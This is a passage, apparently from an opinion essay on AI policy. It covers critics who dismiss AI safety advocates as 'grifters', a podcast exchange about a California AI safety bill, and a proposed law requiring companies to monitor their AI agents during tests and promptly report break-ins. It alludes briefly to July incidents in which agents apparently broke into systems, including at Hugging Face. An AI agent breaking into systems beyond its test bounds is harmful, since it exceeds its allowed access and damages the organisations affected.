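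The phrase "AI safety grifters" groups the people who want such failures prevented with the companies that cause them. In the May episode, Hanna said an AI safety bill in California had crowded out laws on discrimination and workers' rights. Maréchal said progressive groups in Washington hoped to find policies that would serve both causes, which she thought was impossible because she considered the risk of extinction made up. The July incidents suggest at least one such policy, a law requiring companies to monitor their agents during tests and report break-ins promptly. Such a law would have helped Hugging Face whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence.
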